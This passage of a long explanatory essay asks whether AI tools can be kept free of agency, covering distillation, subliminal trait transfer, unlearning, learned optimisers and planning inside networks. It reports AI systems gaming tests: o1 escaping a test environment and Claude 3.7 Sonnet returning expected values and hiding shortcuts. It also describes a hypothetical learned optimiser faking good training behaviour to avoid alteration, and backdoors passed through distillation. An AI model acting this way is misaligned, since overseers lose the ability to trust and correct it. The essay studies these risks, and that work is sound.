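Developers of general-purpose language models do rely on teachers that learned by trial and error. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes one in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1 is a reasoning model, which means that it writes out long chains of working before it answers. DeepSeek trained an initial version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning on top of a model that had learned to predict text. For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers, and a simple program gave each a reward r, mainly for a correct final result. The training program then calculated

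A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

and made answers with a positive A more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each correct answer gets about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Over the course of training, the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

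DeepSeek then compared two ways of giving a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, the same kind of ability. It trained one copy to imitate 800,000 examples it had generated with R1, without reinforcement learning. It trained another with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science. The table gives the percentage of problems each copy solved at the first attempt.

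| Test | Distilled from R1 | Reinforcement learning only |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 72.6 | 47.0 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 94.3 | 91.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 62.1 | 55.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.2 | 40.2 |

Distillation produced better results on every test, but the comparison leaves out the resources used to build R1, so it shows only that distillation is efficient for someone who already has a strong teacher. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond human intelligence may still take more powerful base models and more reinforcement learning. If so, somebody has to train the strongest teacher directly.

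*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026), however, found that reinforcement learning nearly always beat distillation on the same questions, and that distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both. The paper used much smaller teachers than R1, and teacher strength may explain much of the difference in results.

It is also unclear how much of a reasoning model's skill comes from the rewards. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) measured how often a model gets a problem right at least once in k attempts. It concluded that reinforcement learning does not take a model beyond what the underlying text predictor could already do, whereas distillation adds new reasoning patterns from a stronger teacher. If that is right, some of what R1 passed to its students may have come from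 its much larger text-trained base rather than from its rewards. The paper's comparison with distillation used models with about 7 billion parameters, and the result may not hold for the far larger reinforcement learning runs developers have done since.

By 2026, several developers had made distillation a standard step in building their main models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate experts for mathematics, programming, agent tasks and instruction following, each partly by reinforcement learning, and then combining them into one student model. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) counts more than ten teachers in that project and lists similar work by other groups. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) claims that its student model matched or exceeded the strongest teacher in most domains.

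These projects use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every next word. Training reduces the sum, over all possible next words v, of

S(v) log [S(v) / T(v)],

where S(v) is the student's probability for the word and T(v) is the teacher's. If the student gives a probability of 0.5 to a word that the teacher rates at 0.01, that word adds about 2 to the sum, and if they agree it adds nothing. The student thus gets correction in situations that its own mistakes lead to, which plain imitation of finished examples doesn't provide.

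On-policy distillation can transfer less of a teacher's improvement on problems outside the training range, which matters to anyone who wants a broadly useful tool. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. They turned it into a teacher using reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, then distilled the teacher into a fresh copy of the original. The student gained 93–96% of the teacher's improvement on problems with 11 to 14 operations, but only 76–86% on problems with 15 to 17, which neither model had practised.

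Larger models did worse on problems outside the range of their training. Across several sets of training problems, student models reached 96–103% of their teachers' scores on mathematics similar to what they had trained on, but on harder competition problems they scored 2–16% below the model they had started from. Using a stronger, independently trained teacher did not remove this loss by itself, but combining a stronger teacher with broader training did. A narrow tool may therefore need only a narrow teacher, while a general one needs training that covers most of what people will ask of it.

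R1-Zero is a doubtful example of a hazardous agent. Its "actions" in training were words in an answer to a mathematics or programming problem, and nobody rewarded it for its answers' effects on the world. It learned to reason at length, which adds to agentic capability, but it could not act on its conclusions unless someone connected it to other software. DeepSeek-V4's expert in agent tasks is closer to the teacher that the objection describes. But DeepSeek included that expert to make the student good at agent tasks, and a developer who wanted a tool could try leaving it out. None of these projects reports what the student would lose in science or mathematics without that expert.

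### Human text as the teacher

All the language models above began as predictors of text, most of it written by people. People are agents, and their writing records what happened when they ran experiments, attempted proofs and negotiated, including when they failed. A predictor trained on this writing gets some of the benefit of their exploration without anyone building an AI agent to explore. Gwern thought the risk of a tool containing dangerous planning was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could imitate agents. The human writing that replaces an AI teacher might therefore also introduce agency into the predictor.

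Chess gives a rough measure of how well a model can learn a skill from text. Ruoss and colleagues included GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct in their comparison, a language model that learned from text and then from instructions and was not built for chess. It played respectably, but much worse than the network that learned from Stockfish. Against other programs on Lichess, it earned a rating of 1755, compared with the network's 2299, and it solved 66.5% of the puzzles, compared with 95.4%.

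*DeepSeek-R1* argues that human examples limit a model's performance, because a model that copies human reasoning cannot discover better ways to reason that people don't use. R1-Zero's improvement on competition problems supports this. But a program that could check final answers was all R1-Zero needed to improve on its starting point. DeepSeek also found human-style examples essential for open-ended questions and creative writing, where it had no reliable way to calculate a reward.

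The ceiling applies to imitating human judgement, so a predictor that learns from measurements, as AlphaFold 2 did, can exceed it. Where a computer can check answers, as in much of mathematics and programming, a model can improve by trial and error inside a closed exercise. Fields with neither an archive of measurements nor an automatic check are harder. In these, a tool that learns from human writing may reach about the level of the people who wrote it, and going further requires new evidence. Scientists can collect that evidence themselves, but an agent might do it sooner.

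### What a student can inherit

A developer who uses an agent as the teacher might pass on more than the intended skill. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can transmit a preference to another through data that seem unrelated to that preference, an effect called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeats the subliminal learning procedure with openly available models. An experimenter instructs a language model, called the teacher, to love cats. The teacher then answers prompts that ask for number sequences, and a filter removes anything that refers to cats. Finally, the experimenter trains a fresh copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining examples and asks it questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

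The student often names cats, although it has seen only numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) quotes one student's reply as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, and also in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the effect required the teacher and the student to share a base model, meaning that both began as copies of the same trained network.

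A simplified calculation shows why a shared base should matter. Let θ stand for the original model's parameters, and suppose that acquiring the preference changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount δ. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about Jδ, where the matrix J records how strongly each output responds to each parameter. A student that starts at θ and reduces the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's takes its first step in the direction JᵀJδ. The overlap between that step and δ is

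δᵀJᵀJδ = ‖Jδ‖²,

which cannot be negative. Even when the prompts only ask for numbers, the student's first step cannot go against the teacher's change, and it will usually go partly along with it. A student with a different base has a different J, so this argument no longer applies.

Later experiments suggest that the shared-base condition is less strict. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used number sequences to pass animal preferences between small models. When the teacher and student shared a base, 97% of students developed a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting parameters and were trained on their data in a different order, 19% of students did, with a median increase of 0.8 points. A different base therefore greatly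 weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

On-policy distillation gave less protection. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The student receives the teacher's probabilities for every word, including animal names, even when the text mentions no animals. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the calculation, much less of the preference passed to the student. Because several developers now use on-policy distillation for their main models, this result matters more in practice than the one with number sequences.

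Researchers disagree about what causes subliminal learning. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of training that saves computation by adjusting a small add-on to a network instead of all its parameters, but Tang and colleagues also produced the effect by training every parameter. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that students can pick up traits related, but not identical, to the teacher's. Other experiments have transferred capabilities and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers).

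This evidence is a reason for caution about using an agent as a teacher, but it doesn't prove that the agent's goals would pass to the student. Tang and colleagues tested preferences for animals, trees and colours, mostly in models with 160 million parameters. As *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out, a student of an owl-loving teacher may have acquired only the concept of an owl, not the liking for it. A goal that affects behaviour only in rare circumstances would be harder to detect than a favourite animal. Filtering the teacher's outputs for suspicious content is not enough. A developer would do better to start the student from a different base and restrict what it learns to something like the chess network's win percentages, which leave less room for anything else to transfer.

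### Building first and removing afterwards

Armstrong imagined developers who build a system with goals and then remove the goals. Nobody has shown how to do that reliably, but experiments on removing knowledge give some idea of the difficulty. Machine unlearning is further training that aims to remove one capability from a trained model while keeping the rest. It usually suppresses the capability instead of deleting it, and brief retraining brings it back.

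Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, looked for a more lasting method. They trained one small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English alone. To remove the Korean, they adjusted the bilingual model until its outputs almost perfectly matched those of the English-only model in both languages. It still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A student model that started from random parameters and was trained on the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. So two models can behave almost identically while one of them retains a hidden ability.

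Lee and colleagues therefore suppressed the Korean with a standard unlearning method and then distilled the model into a randomly initialised student, which kept the English and was much slower to relearn the Korean. The same procedure worked on a model that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. This fits the research on subliminal learning, since a student with random parameters shares no base with its teacher. Success depended on how cleanly the teacher had unlearned. In arithmetic, the best unlearning method left the teacher with 80% accuracy on the skills it was supposed to keep and 1.3% on those it was supposed to forget. Another method left its teacher with 62% and 6.8%, and the student distilled from that teacher resisted relearning less well.

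Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. They set the student's initial parameters to

(1 − α) θ + αβN,

where θ now stands for the suppressed model's parameters, N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise, and α sets how much of the original to overwrite. A higher α makes the removal more lasting but the repair more costly. At its strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of a model that had never seen the unwanted material, for 60–80% of the computing cost. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

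The alternative is to keep the material out of the training data from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on text from which they had removed documents related to biological weapons. Their filter first flagged documents that contained enough terms from a list, which were fewer than 10% of all documents. In one version the researchers discarded every flagged document, and in another they used a small classifier to choose which ones to keep during the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

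The filtered models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text, over ten times more than models with safeguards added after training. These results suggest that an automatic check that takes little computation is enough for one well-defined subject at this scale, although Lee and colleagues had called filtering impractical because somebody would have to check the whole training set.

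A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt or connects the model to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding a safeguard after training helped with this, but none of the defences they tried withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied it with documents.

Neither experiment tried to remove goals or the ability to plan, and filtering may be much less suited to that. A developer can list the words that mark a document as being about dangerous viruses, but no similar list would pick out documents that teach planning, because almost everything people write involves someone pursuing an aim. Unlearning a goal would be harder to check than unlearning a language. Lee and colleagues could check for hidden Korean by retraining the model on Korean text, but a developer checking for a hidden goal would first have to guess the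 goal.

The order of the work also determines whether a hazardous system ever exists. Developers who filter successfully never hold a model with the dangerous knowledge. If they build first and remove the knowledge afterwards, the full model exists from the end of training until they delete every copy, and the removal does not affect a copy stolen during that time. Even the suppressed version is sensitive, because a little retraining restores the knowledge it seems to have lost, and the developers must run it at length to train the student.

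An original that is dangerous only for what it knows poses a risk in this period because people might steal or misuse it. If the original is an agent with its own goals, the developers also have to contain it while they test it, alter it and use it as a teacher. They can reduce the risk by shortening this period, keeping the system off the internet and limiting who has access. But they have a reason to keep the original after the student is finished, because it could teach the next student.

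## Can a predictor become an agent during training?

A developer who trains a tool on recorded measurements or text, with no agent as a teacher, may still not know what the training has produced. If planning helps a network give accurate answers, training may produce planning. Several writers have argued that training a very capable tool would also produce goals, in which case the tool itself would be the dangerous agent.

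These arguments tend to merge three abilities, which are computing a plan, representing other people's goals, and selecting outputs to reach a goal of one's own. A route planner computes a plan when it finds roads that lead to the coast. A traffic forecaster represents other people's goals if it predicts a jam by reasoning that drivers want to get home for dinner. The route planner would be selecting outputs to reach a goal of its own if it chose which route to display in order to bring drivers back to the app. Only the third ability counts as goal-directedness, and a system can have the other two without it.

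A network that learns to predict beginners' chess moves may have to represent a beginner's wish to win, and even the two-move trap the beginner is planning. But it also has to predict the beginner's blunders. A network that chose moves in order to win would leave those blunders out, so its predictions would be worse.

### Strong answers and strong search

Yudkowsky's argument starts with the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can calculate exactly what a sequence of turns will do to a cube, but there is no perfect measure of how many turns separate a scrambled cube from a solved one. According to *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in at most 20. Researchers needed new mathematics, new code and a cluster of computers to find those solutions, because human intuition about cubes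 could not have found them.

Yudkowsky was answering Karnofsky's picture of a tool that runs a human-quality method of prediction on faster hardware. The argument can be set out like this:

1. On a hard problem nobody can check every option, so the quality of an answer depends on the method of search.
2. Past some point, better answers require better methods, which somebody has to invent.
3. Therefore a tool that improves on humanity's best answers must be able to do original research and write its own code.

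The weakest premise is that the tool has to do the inventing. In the cube example, people invented the method, and the program they wrote only searches cube positions. Likewise, DeepMind's researchers designed AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures without inventing anything. Yudkowsky's premise is more plausible for a tool that has to answer questions in every field, because its designers could not prepare a method for each one.

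Even if the argument succeeds, it only establishes agentic capability. Yudkowsky lists four parts that a general planning tool would need and that nobody had explained how to build: a grasp of what the user wants, a model of the world, a planner that doesn't check every option, and a way of explaining the result. None of these is a goal of the tool's own, since the first represents the user's goal and the planner computes plans.

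Yudkowsky describes how a tool could acquire such a goal through its explanations. If it chooses explanations by their predicted effect on the user, it has an incentive to steer the user. He borrows an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and the tool replies, accurately, that death is certain and close. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost. This tool is dangerous because its designers scored its answers by their consequences. The example is a good reason not to score answers that way, but it doesn't show that powerful search leads to goals by itself.

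Bostrom tries to supply this missing step. A sophisticated search has limited computing time, so it must decide where to look first and when to give up. Gwern summarises the worry as "planning how to plan". While planning its search, the tool might discover instrumental drives (subgoals that help with almost any task, such as getting more computing power) and act on them. Bostrom's premises are that a strong search manages its own resources, that acquiring more resources is sometimes the best way to finish a search, and that the search can choose to do so.

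The last premise is the weakest. The A* method that Yudkowsky would use for a route planner already manages its resources by spending its time on the most promising routes. But it can only choose which junction to explore next, so it cannot choose to rent another computer, however useful that would be. Bostrom's scenario requires a search that represents the machine it runs on and can affect that machine. A language model comes closer to this than a route planner does, since it has learned about computers from text and a scaffold may let it run commands.

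Bostrom expects dangerous plans to appear only once the software is capable enough. Gwern suggests the reverse, that developers may have to elicit the creativity behind such plans to make a tool that capable. This is a version of the threshold claim, but Gwern does not say where the threshold lies.

### Learned optimisers

Neither argument explains why training would produce a search. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, tried to work out when it would. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very well, but it is not an optimiser by this definition because its designer did the searching.

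Training is an optimiser that searches for parameters that reduce the loss. If it produces a model that is also an optimiser, that model may have a different objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns rewards for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody could tell which until it entered a maze with blue doors.

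They use a simple model to show when a learned optimiser would pay. Suppose a task comes in N varieties, each of which needs a different strategy. Training has a total of P bits of optimisation to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of strategies still under consideration. It can spend them on tuning strategies in advance, which spreads them across all N varieties, or it can spend f(x) of them on building an internal search that contributes x bits to whichever variety comes up. Each variety then receives

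(P − f(x)) / N + x.

If P is 10,000 and, purely for illustration, f(x) = x², the best choice with 10 varieties of task is x = 5. This raises the total from 1,000 bits to 1,002.5, so internal search adds little. With 100 varieties, the best choice is x = 50, which raises the total from 100 bits to 125. Internal search therefore becomes more useful as tasks become more varied. Noughts and crosses needs no internal search, because a few fixed rules are enough to play it perfectly.

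Hubinger and colleagues identify several other influences on whether training produces a learned optimiser. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a general method for solving mazes can be shorter than a list of every turn in a long maze. A penalty on running time works against internal search. Training also improves a network in small steps, so it may never reach a search routine that is useless until most of its parts are in place. Predicting people could make a learned optimiser more likely, since a network that can reason about how people pursue goals might use the same reasoning to pursue its own. This last influence applies directly to models trained on human text but hardly at all to models trained on protein structures.

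The argument for danger has three premises: varied tasks favour internal search, a system that searches has a coherent objective, and that objective may differ from the intended one. The second is the weakest. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they are assuming it, which they call reasonable, but they think it unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

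Search is dangerous when its objective concerns the wider world, but the objective might concern only the task. For example, if AlphaFold 2's gradual rearrangement of a difficult protein counts as search, pursuing its objective more effectively would presumably only produce better structure predictions.

Hubinger and colleagues also describe a case that training could not expose. A capable learned optimiser with the wrong objective might understand that it was in training and perform well temporarily to avoid being altered. Its training loss would look the same as an honest predictor's. They said in 2019 that existing systems did not produce dangerous learned optimisers, and that nobody knew whether later ones would.

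### Skill at long tasks

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, reaches a similar conclusion without any claim about what happens inside a network. He argues from behaviour:

1. Long tasks in the real world run into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. A system that reliably completes them must return to its target after each obstacle.
3. Returning to a target whatever gets in the way is what wanting looks like from outside.
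4. So the better a system is at long tasks, the more it will behave as though it wants things.

Soares thinks this is close to a tautology. He adds, with less argument, that the target may differ from the one the developers trained for. For example, evolution selected people for having descendants, but people invented contraception. A system with the wrong target would treat an attempt to switch it off as an obstacle to reaching that target.

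The argument is strongest for a system that carries out the task itself. If a tool only plans the construction of a bridge, the engineers deal with any late delivery or flooded site and return to the tool with a new question. To apply the argument to such a tool, Soares would need a further premise, that writing a good plan takes the same persistence as carrying one out. He could reply that a good plan has to anticipate trouble, and that a system which anticipates trouble well has in effect practised overcoming it. That is a fair case for agentic capability, but the system's persistence could still be limited to the requested task. A chess program steers towards checkmate from almost any position, which Soares accepts is wanting in his sense, yet it does nothing to stop its owner from closing the window.

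In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, Soares and Yudkowsky argue that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. They cite OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of a test environment to fix a broken test, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem. Users reported that Claude hid these shortcuts in other files.

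But both models had gone through reinforcement learning, and the page itself attributes the cheating to training that rewards a model for cheating that goes unnoticed. A network that only learns to predict recorded text receives no such reward. The examples are therefore good evidence about agents, and about tools that developers make by rewarding results, but they provide little evidence about predictors.

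### Planning inside a chess network

Researchers have looked directly for planning by examining the intermediate values that networks compute. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied a network from Leela Chess Zero. The full program searches through possible moves, but they used only the network, which takes one position and gives a probability for each legal move.

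They started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept 22,500 that this network solved but a smaller one did not. For each puzzle they made a slightly altered version, such as one with an extra pawn, in which the winning move no longer worked. They ran the network on both versions and copied its internal numbers for a single square from the altered run into the original run. If the network's confidence in the winning move then fell sharply, that square held information the network needed.

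One important square was where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. Replacing that square's numbers at the tenth of 15 layers with those from the altered position reduced the network's confidence by an average of 1.88 on a log-odds scale, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The average reduction was only 0.55 for the most influential of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands. A simple classifier trained on the network's internal numbers identified the second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when the network's parameters were random.

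Jenner and colleagues traced part of the mechanism to a component that carries information from the later move's square back to the immediate move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, zeroing one number in that component, out of about 1.5 million of its type in the network, reduced a 50% probability to 18% or less.

They had examined only one line of play, in puzzles chosen because they were hard. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that Leela can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that habits learned in training can override look-ahead, so knowing that a network contains a planning routine is not enough to predict what it will do.

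This network's developers trained it as a predictor, to match the results of searches by an earlier Leela model, much as Ruoss and colleagues trained theirs on Stockfish's evaluations. The experiment therefore shows that training on prediction alone can produce planning, at least when the data come from a planner. The network uses this planning to choose chess moves, and nothing in the results suggests that it has goals outside the game.

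### Planning in a puzzle-solving agent

The clearest case of a system learning to plan without a planner to copy comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained an agent over 250 million moves, which had no built-in planning routine and no explicit model of how the puzzle works.

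Bush and colleagues decided to count the agent as planning if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. To look for plans, they trained simple classifiers on the agent's internal numbers. For every square of the grid, the classifiers predicted whether the agent would later step there, whether it would push a box from there, and in which direction. They did far better than classifiers given only the puzzle. Their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, which grew from both ends at once. Sometimes the agent began with an obvious route, dropped it when it proved impossible, and formed a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five turns before moving, its plans became more accurate.

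To test whether the agent used these plans, they built 200 levels with a short and a long path for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long path for a box. They then altered the agent's internal numbers to favour the long path. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the agent solved the level by the long path after they altered its final layer.

| What the altered plan concerned | Using the classifiers' directions | Using random directions |
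|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 98.8 | 27.8 |
| The path of a box | 80.6 | 4.1 |

This agent fits the definition of a learned optimiser well. However, it was trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for solving levels, so it was an agent from the start and chose its moves for their results. The experiment confirms that training can produce a search procedure that nobody designed. It leaves open whether a predictor would develop one without a planner's output to copy, and language models provide better evidence on that question.

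### Planned rhymes

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, they found internal activity representing "rabbit". The model then wrote a line about hunger that ended in "starving rabbit". When they suppressed the activity, the model ended the line with "powerful habit" instead and changed the earlier words to fit. They also injected activity for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

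Anthropic first trained Haiku to predict text, then trained it further as an assistant, partly by reinforcement learning, so the result alone can't show which stage produced the planning. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because the model is not public.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, ran a broader test on 23 public models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For nearly all of them, they tested both the base version, which has only learned to predict text, and the version trained to follow instructions. They looked for forward planning, in which the model represents a later word early on, and backward planning, in which it uses that representation to choose the words in between.

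Their main method was to steer the rhyme. They averaged a model's internal numbers at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added one and a half times the difference at a single point in a new poem. Steered models usually produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed without steering. Without steering, one model followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", so the change affected the middle of the line as well as the end.

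To check for backward planning, Maar and colleagues took second lines that a model had written for rhyming couplets, removed the first line and the last word, and had the model supply the missing word. Every model they tested chose a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance, so the middle of the line already made the rhyme more likely. They concluded that this kind of planning is universal and appears in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. Base models also planned, though they rhymed less well than their instruction-trained versions. However, base models may have learned from some text written by reward-trained models, because such text is now common online.

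*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found less evidence of planning. Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from the models' internal activations at the line break in three model families, and more easily in larger models. But only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. The other models retrieved the rhyme from the rhyming word in the first line when they needed it, and changing their activations at the line break had almost no effect. Maar and colleagues had often changed activations at the rhyming word, so some of their success may come from altering what the model later retrieves, with no plan stored in advance.

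*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also questions how early planning appears. Among Qwen-3 models, steering changed the final rhyme only in those with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and the models showed little sign of preparing for the new rhyme in the words before it. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes models trained purely by prediction to find paths through networks of points. Most of what they computed in advance concerned the next few words, though some concerned the end of the path.

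Together, these studies make it likely that learning to predict text produces some planning, and that the plans are usually short. They disagree about how many models plan and how large a model must be to do so. Planning a line of verse is much simpler than planning a research project, and a reasoning model does much of its planning in the text it writes, where people can read it.

### World models do not have to contain agents

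Predictors and agents also have something in common that makes the two easy to confuse. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any sufficiently general agent must have learned to predict its environment. They define a world model as an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in one state leads to another given state. Their agent can pursue sequences of up to n subgoals, and its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can recover an estimate P̂ that satisfies

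|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For an optimal agent and an event with probability 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51 and at most 0.01 when n is 5,001. Agents that can handle longer tasks must therefore contain more accurate models.

In the proof, the agent is given choices between two goals. Suppose a maintenance robot can succeed either by repairing a machine or by fetching an engineer. If the robot is good at its job and fetches the engineer, an observer learns that the repair was less likely to succeed than fetching the engineer. Observing many such choices narrows down the probabilities without anyone looking inside the robot.

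The theorem assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment, that every state is reachable and that the rules never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of the state. Richens and colleagues tried the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agent failed completely at some goals. A second theorem shows that the result depends on long tasks, because an agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action need not have learned a world model.

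The theorem does not prove the converse, that a good world model must contain an agent. A table that lists P for every state and action is a perfect world model, yet it has no goal and makes no choices. DeepMind's FGN predicts how the atmosphere will change over the next six hours, and it has no goal for what the weather should be. Richens and colleagues claim only that an agent's choices contain the information in a world model, not that the agent uses that model to plan.

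The theorem does show that little has to be added to a predictor to make an agent. Given an accurate world model and a clearly stated objective, a planning program can work out what to do without further experience. That planning program is Tallinn's "master" program, and someone still has to write it and give it a goal.

Richens and colleagues also conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. This favours tools, because building an agent does not avoid the work of building a predictor, though an agent may help to collect the data. They suggest extracting world models from capable agents to make those agents safer. A developer who got a tool that way would have built the agent first, but the theorem does not imply that this is the only way to get one.

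### Imitated agents and goals of one's own

Language models routinely represent other people's goals. A model predicting the next line of a negotiation will do better if it can tell what each side wants. Gwern points out that learning to imitate is itself a form of reinforcement learning from recorded data, and cites Decision Transformer, which learns to predict the next action in a record from the actions so far and the total reward still to come. If a user asks it to continue a record that ends in a high reward, it predicts actions that tend to earn one, so a pure predictor can produce goal-directed behaviour on request.

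The goal in such a case comes from the prompt. The same model will continue a miser's letters or a philanthropist's, and a careless plan as readily as a careful one. This is somewhat reassuring if a person only reads the output, although an imitated swindler can still give persuasive advice. It is much less reassuring if a scaffold carries out whatever the imitated character decides, because the effects are then the same whether the goal belongs to the model or to the character. Developers can avoid this hazard by not connecting the model to anything.

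A predictor with a goal of its own might give up some accuracy to bring about an outcome, or steer towards the same result in answers to unrelated questions. The studies of planning looked for checkmates, box routes and rhymes, which all belong to the model's task, and did not test for either behaviour. Their methods also depended on knowing what to look for. Jenner and colleagues had the solution to each puzzle, and Maar and colleagues chose the rhymes, but nobody has an equivalent list of the goals that training might produce by accident.

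A model scored against recorded data, such as FGN, cannot improve its training score by influencing the world, so there is reason to doubt that learning to predict would give it goals about the world. Such a goal could survive training only if the model predicted just as well with it as without it, as a learned optimiser might if it performed well to avoid being altered. No experiment described here has found such a goal in a model trained only to predict, but low loss cannot rule one out. Bengio and colleagues therefore designed Scientist AI to make such goals less likely to form.

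## Can training be designed to keep agency out?

Scientist AI is the most developed design for a capable predictor with no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, and twelve co-authors proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, to build it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) made the mathematical case for the design, listing the conditions that training would have to meet and proving a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor.

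Proponents of Scientist AI trace unwanted goals to two features of current training. Language models learn to imitate human writing and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers for their effects on the people who rate them, which favours answers that influence people. To avoid both problems, Scientist AI's developers rewrite the training data so that the model has to explain what people say instead of imitating it, and they never reward the model for the effects of its answers.

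A non-technical overview listed on LawZero's *Research* page describes agency as a combination of affordances (the means to affect the world), goal-directedness and intelligence. LawZero wants to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

### One sentence through three stages

Suppose the company that collects tolls on a bridge issues a press release with the sentence "The bridge can carry 40-tonne lorries." An ordinary language model trained on the release becomes slightly more likely to write those words.

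The first stage in Scientist AI is contextualisation. A program rewrites a claim such as "The bridge can carry 40-tonne lorries" as "The toll company stated on 3 March 2026 that the bridge can carry 40-tonne lorries", which is true even if the bridge is about to collapse. The program keeps the plain factual form for direct measurements, such as a sensor reading of how far the deck sagged, and for computed results and proven statements. It treats almost everything else as a report of what somebody said. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the similar example of a company's statement that its product is safe, which is evidence only that the company made the statement.

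Contextualisation also covers text that makes no claim. A placard that reads "Save our bridge!" becomes a record that a resident held up those words, so the model treats the resident's aim as something to explain. Developers also don't have to settle whether a moral claim can be true or false, because everyone can agree that somebody made it. Bengio and colleagues specify what the rewriting program must achieve but have no finished algorithm for it.

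In the second stage, the developers train the predictor, Q. It takes a context x and a statement y, and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. The target of training is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

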